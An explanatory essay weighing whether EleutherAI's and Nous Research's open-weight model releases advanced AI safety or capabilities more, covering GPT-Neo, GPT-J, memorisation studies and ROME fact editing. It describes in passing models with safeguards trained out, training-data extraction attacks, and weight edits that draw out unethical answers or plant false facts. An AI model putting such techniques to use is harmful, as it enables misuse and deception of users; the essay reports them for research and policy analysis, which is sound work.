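# Do volunteer open-model groups speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety?

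## The dispute and how to judge it

EleutherAI and Nous Research publish large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for anyone to download. Both began as groups of volunteers who met online, EleutherAI in 2020 and Nous in 2022. They mainly publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the weights once copies are in circulation. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such releases have done more to make AI safe or to make it powerful.

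The case for releasing large models is that it gives outside researchers access to them. A few companies build most of these models and keep the weights private, so outsiders can ask a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. EleutherAI argues that independent researchers must be able to study these systems, above all for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment (the effort to make a model pursue the aims people intend). In 2021, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* made the stronger claim that some important safety research is impossible without access to a large model. Safety was never the only motive. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI had stifled both innovation and research on the technology's "capabilities, limitations, and biases" by not releasing GPT-3, its 2020 large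 language model.

Critics answer that nobody can restrict a public download to safety researchers. The same weights also help start-ups that want better products and people who want a model without safeguards, and each open release may push the next group to publish something stronger. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that new open models arrive every few weeks, with capabilities a few months behind the best closed ones. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately trained the safeguards out. He also reported that people who produce child sexual abuse images favour open models because these run offline, where moderators have little chance to intervene. His evidence covers open models in general, so it shows that the harm is real but not how much of it comes from volunteer groups.

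Neither camp denies the other's main point. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) accept that open weights allow more open research and testing, but add that the weights also make risks harder to manage. On the other side, in *EleutherAI*, an account of the group by its own members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) concede that public research can spread knowledge with harmful uses, and that they could not scrutinise every discussion as closely as their major releases. The two camps still disagree about the size of each effect.

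### The groups

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. According to Phang and colleagues, most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. There was no formal membership and no pay, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, people lost interest or delivered their share late or never. In early 2023 the group incorporated as a non-profit research institute. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It divides its work into open infrastructure, the science of how models learn, and safety.

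Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, traced Nous Research to volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter in 2022 and made their own versions of models that larger developers had published. By April 2025 it was a venture-funded company of about 20 people. Unlike EleutherAI, Nous says its mission is to serve human rights and freedoms by spreading open models and supporting their unrestricted use. It directs its research at improving what those models can do, and its recruitment page says it wants to "outpace closed tech-giants". A finding that Nous had done more for capabilities than for safety would hardly count as a failure by its own standards, whereas the same finding about EleutherAI would weaken the reason it gave for publishing.

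The word "volunteer" therefore best fits the models that EleutherAI released in 2021 and 2022 and the first ones from Nous. Later work came from organisations with paid staff, though volunteers still took part in some of it.

### What weights allow

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern in them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats most of what follows as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already produced. One way to do that is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip pretraining and go straight to fine-tuning,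 which is cheap. A university group with a single graphics processor can therefore do serious work on an open model, and a lone user can remove its refusals.

The usual alternative to weights is an API (application programming interface), which lets a user's software send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. To see what difference this makes, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, read papers that named one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. They compared the 258 that needed the weights with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the researchers' uses of the models into eight kinds.

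Only prompting, which covers any study of inputs and outputs, needs no weights at all. Closed models allow fine-tuning and the examination of internals to a limited degree. The other five kinds of use require weights outright:

- pretraining a model further on a large new body of text
- compressing it to run on smaller machines
- combining it with another model
- testing it on different hardware
- modifying it in some other way

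Researchers fine-tuned models in 67% of the 258 papers and examined them in 27%. In the closed-model papers, they did almost nothing but prompt the models. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a downloaded model because their copy doesn't change, but nobody can repeat one on an old version of a closed model after the company withdraws it.

Two papers that Miller and colleagues describe show that a project's method is a poor guide to its aim. In one, researchers edited single layers of a model and found that even small edits could bring out unethical answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance, which helps anyone who has to assess a modified model. In the other, a team fine-tuned open models on chemistry data until one of them beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. Both teams needed the models' weights, but the first did safety research (work to understand, predict or prevent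 harmful behaviour or misuse) and the second did capabilities research (work to make models able to do more, or the same at lower cost).

None of the eight families came from EleutherAI or Nous, so the study shows what access to weights makes possible, but not how useful these two groups' models were. It also covers only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but may keep the training data and training code private. A fully open model comes with all three, so a researcher can trace a behaviour back to the text that taught it. Such openness has become rarer. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025) reports that most downloaded models in 2022 disclosed meaningful information about their training data, but fewer than 40% did by 2025.

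### Four questions

A single release can have several effects, and the two camps often misunderstand each other because each is thinking of a different one. Four questions distinguish these effects.

1. **What safety research did it enable?** Only work that needed the release counts in full. Researchers who merely prompted an open model could often have done the same study through a company's API.
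2. **Did it advance the frontier?** The frontier is the most capable set of models in existence at a given time. EleutherAI set out to copy a model that OpenAI already had, and a copy does not move the frontier by itself. The data, code or methods that its makers publish along the way might do so, if leading developers take them up.
3. **Whom did it give capabilities they lacked?** This is diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to new people. They may be students, small companies or abusers. A model well behind the frontier can matter a great deal here, because the right comparison is with what those people had before.
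4. **What would have happened without it?** The difference between the actual course of events and that alternative is the release's counterfactual effect. If someone else would have published a similar model three months later, the release earns credit for three months of research and blame for three months of misuse.

Outsiders might also be able to study a model without its weights being released. Miller and colleagues point out that closed developers could in theory offer researchers much deeper access through their APIs, but that worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue hold them back. The argument for open weights is strongest where companies refuse such access.

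### Two meanings of "more"

Even if everyone agreed on how much safety and capabilities work a release had made possible, they could still disagree about which field it had helped more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety field has 50 researchers and a capabilities field has 5,000. A new open model makes its users more productive, which is equivalent to adding 10 researchers in safety and 100 in capabilities. Suppose also that each field would need ten more years to finish its work at its old size, and that extra researchers shorten that time in proportion.

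| Invented example | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers before the release | 50 | 5,000 |
| Equivalent researchers added | 10 | 100 |
| Growth of the field | 20% | 2% |
| Years to finish the remaining work | 8.3 | 9.8 |

Capabilities gained ten times as much in absolute terms, and safety gained ten times as much in proportion.

The right measure depends on how one thinks AI becomes dangerous. One view is that the danger arrives when models reach some level of ability, and that the outcome depends on whether safety researchers have finished their work by then. On that view, the proportional speedup of each field matters. Without the release, both fields finish in ten years. With it, capabilities researchers finish about two months early and safety researchers about twenty months early, which gives safety a lead of nearly eighteen months. The release would do harm only if it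 added more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work to capabilities.

Someone whose main fear is misuse will find percentage growth irrelevant. If every new capability causes some harm and every safety result prevents some, the totals matter. The release then does good only if a unit of safety work prevents at least ten times the harm that a unit of capabilities work causes. That could be true, but it is much harder to believe than the claim that safety grew faster in percentage terms.

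Other views make one of the columns irrelevant. A person who thinks that experiments on present-day models will never solve the problem ignores the twenty months and counts only the two months lost. *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two more positions. People who are confident that solutions will come in time welcome faster progress of every kind, though the post adds that the great majority of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) disagree. Others want careful developers to control the important knowledge about AI and decide who gets access to it. They would consider an open release a loss however much it helped safety relative to capabilities, because it gives up that control.

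The example is also simpler than reality, because much research advances both safety and capabilities. Miller and colleagues describe a team that found a simpler way to train models towards behaviour that people prefer. The method made alignment cheaper and more effective, and the team claimed that one of the models it produced was the strongest of its size at the time. An honest count would include that paper under both safety and capabilities.

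### What the evidence can show

Documented uses are the best evidence of what a release enabled. When researchers report which model they used and what they did to it, a reader can judge whether they needed the weights and whether their aim was safety. But Miller and colleagues warn that their sample supports no conclusions about organisations that do not publish. Academics publish most of their work, companies much less, and abusers none. A count of documented uses will therefore tend to make a release look better for safety than it was, because it includes the safety benefits but misses many of the other effects.

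No document can record what would have happened without a release, so there are only expert estimates. An estimate deserves some weight when the expert knows the field, gives a range and explains the reasoning, and much less when only a single number is available. Even a good estimate is a judgement that nobody can check.

Citations show that researchers noticed a work, but they are poor evidence that anyone used it. Miller and colleagues started with 557 papers that named an open model in the title or abstract, which is a stronger sign of interest than a citation. Their study kept 258 of them, and the rest were often dropped because they mentioned the model only in passing. For Falcon, a model family from the United Arab Emirates, 12% of papers had needed the weights.

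Download counts come last. They are fair evidence of how widely models spread. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were general-purpose systems less than a year old, and infers that new models spread fast. But one person can download the same file many times, and download counts don't show what anyone did with the model. EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models and says that the models enabled research on interpretability, ethics and training dynamics, but the total isn't broken down into safety work, product development, coursework and abuse. Its other headline figure, over 200 papers, counts EleutherAI's own research output, so it doesn't show what outsiders did with the models either.

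## GPT-Neo and the argument for copying GPT-3 in public

GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's first language model, grew out of a copy of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The copy's maker decided not to publish it. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam, fake accounts and false news, so at first the company released only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment and expected AI researchers to eventually need norms about when to hold work back.

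### The unpublished copy of GPT-2

In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, set out to build the full-size GPT-2 himself, although he had never worked with this type of model. He describes the project in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. A Google research programme lent him specialised chips for free and usually gave him more when he said he had too few. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. In June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

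He also wrote an 11,000-word defence of the plan and asked readers to attack it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects the documents, three OpenAI employees then talked with him for about an hour, after which he held some of his beliefs less firmly but still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, then changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers must be used to respecting one another's safety concerns and to waiting while a developer checks its work. A student who overruled OpenAI because he thought GPT-2 was harmless would set a precedent that made this habit harder to form, even if he was right about GPT-2. Six days after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would keep the model private, though he still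 stood by most of what he had written.

The copy was also poor. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported its scores on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters and was already public. Forum readers pointed out that he had therefore given up little, and one suspected he had simply found a flattering way out of an embarrassment. Leahy thought the model's flaws were easy to fix and that another developer could save computing time by starting from his weights.

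Despite his restraint, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a full-size copy later in 2019, stating in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to build on it. OpenAI then released the original. It explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its staged timetable even after others had published larger models because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

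### A much smaller GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in mid-2020. The company sold access through an API and licensed the model itself only to Microsoft. Leahy told VentureBeat that EleutherAI began as "something of a joke", when he suggested in a chat group that someone should copy GPT-3. He, Sid Black and Leo Gao then tried to do it, starting from code Leahy had written for the GPT-2 project.

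They soon ran short of computing power. They estimated that training a model of GPT-3's size would take more than two years on the chips Google had lent them. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, offered its hardware in exchange for an open model its customers could use. Leahy said neither side would pay the other. The team hoped to have something close to GPT-3 by August 2021.

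EleutherAI trained two GPT-Neo models on Google's chips and released them in March 2021. One had 1.3 billion parameters and the other had 2.7 billion, about 1/65 as many as GPT-3. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but with a gap that large, GPT-3 was almost certainly stronger. Phang and colleagues say that the GPT-Neo models were nonetheless the largest English text generators of their kind that anyone could download at the time.

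GPT-Neo did not advance the frontier, so its effects came from giving more people access to existing capabilities. These effects were probably modest for both capabilities and safety, because the full GPT-2 had been public for over a year and was more than half the size of the larger GPT-Neo model. Leahy later said that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had used GPT-Neo models in its work. The release deserves credit only for what Redwood could not have learned from GPT-2.

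### The case EleutherAI made in 2021

A few months after GPT-Neo, EleutherAI published *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which defended its larger plan to build a public model on the scale of GPT-3. The post made five claims to support its conclusion that the release would be good for society overall because of the safety research it enabled.

**Some important safety research requires a large model.** EleutherAI thought that the first AI to transform society might be little more than a bigger version of existing language models. In that case, lessons from existing models would carry over to it. Interpretability researchers need the weights, and some abilities worth studying seem to appear only in larger models. The post cites the ability to do a task better after seeing a few examples.

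The part about weights is sound. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, later added that even research through an API depends on the company's goodwill, since companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. The part about size is a problem for GPT-Neo, which may have been too small to show the abilities EleutherAI most wanted people to study. And the claim supports giving researchers access, which doesn't have to mean publishing the model. A public download does have one advantage. EleutherAI wanted researchers with few resources to be able to work easily, and an application process could well have shut some of them out.

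**Models of GPT-3's size cannot end the world.** The evidence was that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. This inference was weaker in 2021 than it looks now, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could cut off a user. A year without a takeover was therefore weak evidence about a model that anyone could alter in private. But developers have since published far stronger models without that kind of catastrophe, so the claim has held up. OpenAI's leadership also came to see a release at this level as acceptable. In an October 2022 email reproduced by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told the board he would like to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that ran on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it before a competitor did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models.

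A model far too weak to end the world can still help people commit fraud or harass others. The claim does not cover those harms, so the other claims have to address them.

EleutherAI argued that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, because once OpenAI had shown that a simple design worked if it was made big enough, others knew what to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." The post gives no calculation for the figure. It lists large models from other developers, but two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were older than the GPT-3 paper. These two are good evidence that large companies were already moving toward such models regardless of the paper, but they don't support the claim that the paper did the damage.

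EleutherAI's own experience also suggests that a model can be hard to build even when people know it is possible. Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI when he copied GPT-2 and followed the paper as closely as he could, but his model was much worse. He told VentureBeat that copying GPT-3 had proved "very, very hard". The largest language model the group released in its volunteer years had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper may well have given a company with experienced engineers most of what it needed, but it was nearly useless to someone without engineers or computers, who would have found finished weights very useful.

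**Nobody can keep the technology from well-funded actors.** According to the post, OpenAI expected a lead of at most about six months over anyone who copied its work. That estimate alone doesn't address people with little money, so EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the damage. If those actors get the technology anyway, a public release can only affect the remaining 1% of the damage, and even doubling that would hardly matter.

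The arithmetic is correct, but the post gives no evidence for the percentages. It also assumes that the ranking of dangerous actors is fixed. A release might change that ranking, because some people may do little harm today only because they lack a good tool. The makers of child sexual abuse images who favour open models are an example, since they don't need a large budget. Leahy responded to a similar worry, about extremist propaganda, by arguing that hiring a troll farm would be cheaper and easier than using a language model. That may have been true in 2021, but it depends on the price of running a model, which he expected to fall.

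Falling training costs also support EleutherAI's case. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. People with little funding eventually get any given level of capability, so withholding weights only delays them. The value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare.

The post also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. But Google and CoreWeave had chosen to donate those computers, and most people who want to build a large model cannot count on similar donations. Either company could have slowed EleutherAI considerably by refusing.

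EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop. It argued that society did not ban image editing when people began to fake photographs, and should likewise study machine-written text and build defences against it. The post called the alarm over language models close to "security theatre", because a company can put its model behind a paid API and claim to have made the world safer while troll farms and recommendation algorithms continue to do more harm.

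Open weights help defenders, and OpenAI gave the detection of machine-written text as a reason for publishing the full GPT-2. But the maxim against secrecy comes from computer security, where engineers can fix a flaw once they learn of it, and there is no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe false messages. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had already questioned the Photoshop comparison in the argument over GPT-2. One difference is that a forger with an image editor makes each picture by hand, while a language model can write thousands of messages automatically.

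Together, the five claims make a reasonable case that publishing a model well behind the frontier would not help large companies or hostile governments much. They are much weaker on small-scale abuse, where the argument depends on a guess about who causes harm.

### Precedent and the limit

The post does not answer the argument that had stopped Leahy in 2019, which was that even a harmless release can weaken the habit of caution. Showing that GPT-3 is harmless does not rebut that. EleutherAI could reply that it was setting a better precedent, in which a group considers each release, publishes its reasons and says what it would refuse to publish.

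EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might do. That is over 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the post doesn't address the sizes in between. Leahy later described a much stricter rule, under which the group would not release a model that beat the state of the art or was larger than any before it. This rule would limit what the group could release in practice, but the limit rises as other developers build larger and better models. If a company builds a dangerous model and keeps the weights private, releasing a slightly weaker copy no longer breaks the rule.

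Leahy has also said that EleutherAI made at least two discoveries that would have improved capabilities, and at first kept both quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. If so, the group was cautious, but other developers could not imitate a decision they never heard about. They saw EleutherAI release ever larger models. In 2022 Leahy said that several newer open-source groups, some of which had split off from EleutherAI, believed in releasing things by default, and that he strongly disagreed with them. These groups might have believed this without EleutherAI's example. Still, their existence suggests that the practice of releasing models spread more easily than the conditions EleutherAI attached to it.

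### What critics said on the forums

Some people in AI safety asked Leahy why GPT-2 was not enough. They suspected that smaller models would also have the interesting properties of larger ones, and challenged him to name three experiments that needed the exact model he wanted to build. He said that he could have named three, but that the demand missed the point, since he expected to learn most from building large models and studying them closely, without knowing in advance what he would find. That is a fair description of exploratory research, but the same argument would justify building a model of any size.

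Another complaint was that EleutherAI had drawn attention to scaling, the discovery that language models improve predictably as developers make them bigger. Leahy called this hindsight, saying that everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already knew and that it was safety researchers who had failed to notice. This is plausible for the leading laboratories, but it doesn't cover the students and small companies that joined in later, or the thousands of people who came to EleutherAI's server to talk about large models.

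A third critic worried that EleutherAI would accidentally speed up AI capabilities. An EleutherAI member replied that the group's models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks). The member added that there was a significant chance that any useful alignment research would need large language models. The critic agreed that the models helped safety but said that researchers with no interest in safety could use them just as well. In 2022, EleutherAI tried to answer that objection with an argument about which kind of researcher gains more from a release.

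The person who interviewed Leahy in 2022 tried to estimate EleutherAI's net effect, taking the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as one unit. The total ran from one unit of harm to about 3.3 units of good. These are one sympathetic outsider's guesses, and the interviewer admitted that adding up the ends of the ranges is bad statistics. The entries for published data and models, including models that EleutherAI might release later, add up to between 1.8 units of harm and zero. All of the net benefit comes from machine-learning researchers who began to take alignment seriously and core members who changed careers. Leahy said that of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four went into alignment.

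If that is right, the best thing EleutherAI did for safety in these years was to bring people together, and it may not have needed to publish any weights to do so. Leahy thought machine-learning researchers listened because the group built real models. Building models does not require publishing them, but a volunteer group that had promised to copy GPT-3 in public would have found it hard to keep its members, or its access to CoreWeave's computers, without a release.

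### Conjecture and Leahy's later views

In 2022 Leahy and Black left to start Conjecture, an alignment company. Leahy was frustrated that volunteer work was unreliable and wanted more control over what became public. Conjecture kept its research private by default. It also did not release its models, and planned to consult outside alignment researchers before making any exception. The founders expected that serious alignment work would sometimes turn up ways to make models more capable, and they thought such a discovery would be hard to contain on an open chat server. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture said that many other organisations had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one.

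Many people thought this meant Leahy had changed his mind. He denied it, saying repeatedly that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything. The 2021 post supports him, since it names a model that the group would keep private. Copying a model that a company already has is also different from publishing a new idea that might help the company build a better one. Even so, the default had reversed, since he had set out at EleutherAI to build models in order to release them, and at Conjecture a release needed special justification. One of his reasons for the new policy was that nobody can take information back once it is out, which is equally true of weights.

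His view of the old releases was less certain than the one in the 2021 post. In the 2022 interview he said that publishing GPT-J, the larger model that followed GPT-Neo in June 2021, might have been a mistake. On balance he thought it was not, because safety researchers had used EleutherAI's models and he had learned a great deal from building them. He did not think people who disagreed were unreasonable.

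Leahy's later statements, which Buteau summarises from interviews and policy documents in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, are mostly about more powerful systems. In 2023 Leahy called for a moratorium on training with unprecedented amounts of computing power, and he worried that people could copy a powerful open model and strip out its safeguards. In 2026 he announced that Conjecture had ended and joined ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Buteau records Leahy's 2022 defence of the EleutherAI releases but no retraction of them.

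But Leahy has moved away from one of the claims he used to defend them. In 2021 EleutherAI wrote that very little could stop well-funded actors from acquiring models like GPT-3. He now wants governments to stop the world's best-funded companies from building superintelligence, and argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on visible data centres and a concentrated supply of chips. The two positions can be consistent, since a model like GPT-3 needs far less hardware than the systems he wants to ban, but he no longer treats the spread of AI in general as unstoppable.

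## What people did with GPT-J

Two EleutherAI volunteers, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, released GPT-J in June 2021. It had 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest GPT-Neo model but only about 1/29 as many as GPT-3. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), training took about five weeks on chips in Google's cloud. Google donated the computing power. The training text was the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of about 825 gigabytes.

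EleutherAI published the scores below with the model. Each is the percentage of correct answers on a standard test. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a text. PIQA tests physical common sense, and Winogrande tests whether the model can identify the person or thing a pronoun refers to.

| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande |
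|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 51.2 | 50.9 | 70.8 | 59.4 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 62.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 69.7 | 66.1 | 76.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 70.3 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 70.2 |

GPT-J scored about the same as the GPT-3 version of similar size and well below the full GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with about twenty times as much computing power. The comparison is rough, because EleutherAI took some scores from other developers' reports, and the training data for the GPT-3 and EleutherAI models may have included some of the test questions.

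A year after GPT-3, a model at this level did not advance the frontier, except possibly in code. Alberto Romero, a commentator quoted in Analytics India Magazine, thought GPT-J wrote better code than the full GPT-3 because 12% of its training text came from two websites for programmers. Even if he was right, the lead can't have lasted long, because OpenAI described a specialised coding model that same summer.

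For anyone who wanted weights, though, GPT-J was the natural choice. Leahy told VentureBeat that it was the best open model of its type "by a pretty wide margin", and the shortage of alternatives supports his claim. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's next and larger model, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) knew of only four other families of public models of this type with more parameters than GPT-2. One was GPT-Neo, another was Megatron-11B, whose accompanying code did not work, and a third was Chinese. The last, Meta's FairSeq models, did not appear until December 2021. GPT-J was also fairly easy to run. Komatsuzaki said that any hardware with a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory would do, so an expensive gaming computer could run it, although fine-tuning needed much more.

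In his newsletter *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark (2021) of the AI company Anthropic took GPT-J's release as a sign of a "multi-polar AI world" in which more and more groups would decide for themselves how to spread the technology. He was glad that EleutherAI had published its reasons, though he said he might not agree with them all. He found it odd that Google had supplied the computers without giving any reasons.

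### The claim about seven papers

When EleutherAI released its larger model in 2022, Black and colleagues acknowledged that the release might speed up capabilities research but thought the benefits were greater. They called these benefits "not hypothetical" and named seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that the release of "previous models" had "explicitly enabled".

That claim is only partly true. Three of the seven works used a model from EleutherAI, and only one of those three clearly could not have used GPT-2 instead.

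### How much a model memorises

The clearest case is a study of memorisation. Language models can recite parts of their training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if the text contains private details such as someone's phone number. An earlier team had looked for such passages in GPT-2. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training text, and the team identified only 600 memorised examples by hand, or 0.00000015% of the data, which was widely known to be a very loose lower bound.

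Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, could measure memorization much better because EleutherAI had published both the models and the Pile. Under their strict definition, a passage is extractable if the model, given the words that precede it in the training data and always choosing the likeliest next token, reproduces it exactly. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the researchers enter "My phone number is" and check whether the model produces the number.

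Testing GPT-J on the whole Pile would have taken one graphics processor over 30 years, so the researchers used two samples. The first was 50,000 passages chosen at random. The second was roughly 500,000 passages of up to 500 tokens, chosen so that heavily repeated text was as well represented as text that appeared only a few times. For each passage, they gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, about 25 words, and counted a success only if it produced all 50 correctly. They ran this test on GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

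Three things made memorisation more likely:

- **Size.** With each tenfold increase in parameters, the share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points. From the smallest model to GPT-J, that comes to about 32 points.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the Pile, the more likely the model was to recite it. Removing duplicates helps, but the models also memorised some passages that occurred only a few times.
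- **Context.** GPT-J completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

These percentages come from the sample deliberately filled with repeated text, so they are a poor guide to the Pile as a whole. The overall estimate is that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. That is millions of times higher than the earlier figure for GPT-2, mostly because the researchers could now check for memorisation properly.

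Carlini and colleagues tested whether bigger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had learned from different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So perhaps 15% of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) has since criticised other studies for neglecting this problem. It found that a newer open model, tested on endings of only 10 tokens, reproduced text it had never seen about 24% as often as text from its training data. Carlini's study is much less vulnerable to that criticism because it used longer endings and compared the results with GPT-2's.

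A more practical objection is that a real attacker doesn't have the training data to use as prompts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) tested how much this matters for GPT-J. Generating several hundred billion tokens without prompts from the training data recovered about 35% of the passages that the earlier method had found, plus some it had missed. The earlier method therefore gives a reasonable but high estimate of what an attacker could get.

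Carlini's team could not have used GPT-2 or Meta's FairSeq for this work because neither has public training data to compare with the model's output. But most of the team worked at Google, which had large models and datasets of its own, and the study also covered two model families from outside EleutherAI. Google could probably have learned much the same thing without GPT-J. EleutherAI's release let people outside Google check the result and build on it.

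### Changing a fact inside a model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores a fact, such as which sport Megan Rapinoe plays. This is interpretability research. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded part of it through an alignment grant, and the US defence research agency DARPA also provided funding.

A model of this kind processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one word to another, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information held at each word. To find the parts that mattered, the researchers followed three steps:

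1. They gave the model a sentence such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and recorded all its internal states.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer answered "soccer".
3. They put back one of the original states at a time and watched for the right answer to return.

They did this for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the full-size GPT-2. Restoring states just before the answer helped, as expected. Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name also made a large difference, and the MLPs accounted for most of that effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs look up facts about a subject and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

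If that is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix of weights W inside the MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k stands for the subject, and the value holds what the model knows about it. To store a new value, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + v(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The researchers solve for the vector v so that the new matrix returns the desired value for k. The term with C keeps the disturbance to other memories as small as possible.

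In their best-known example, researchers edited GPT-J to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When asked how to get there from Berlin, the edited model suggested a train to Rome. It also placed the tower across from the Vatican. The edit hadn't included either statement, so the model had done more than memorize one phrase.

The researchers then tested thousands of false facts on both models. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each model preferred the new answer to the true one, first with the original wording and then with a rephrasing. The last column shows the share of similar facts about other subjects that stayed correct.

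| Model and method | New fact | Rephrased | Other facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Most of this project would have gone ahead without GPT-J. The main tracing experiment used GPT-2, and ROME's advantage is already clear on that model. Tests on GPT-J showed that the method still worked on a model four times the size, and that ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage to neighbouring facts in the larger model. That confirmation was useful, but saying GPT-J "enabled" the project greatly overstates its role. Some later work on the subject needs no large model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined ROME and three newer editing methods on a toy model with two layers.

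ROME's value for safety is also limited. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model edited to give a new answer about the Space Needle may not apply it when asked about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a way to understand models and did not recommend it for maintaining them. They also warned that someone could use direct editing to plant misinformation.

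### The other five

A third work on the list, TruthfulQA by Lin, Hilton and Evans, did use EleutherAI's models. It is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The researchers found that larger models tended to be less truthful, and the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models showed this clearly. GPT-J made the finding more convincing but wasn't essential to it, because the researchers only needed to ask questions and read the answers, and they saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 and in GPT-3, which they used through OpenAI's API.

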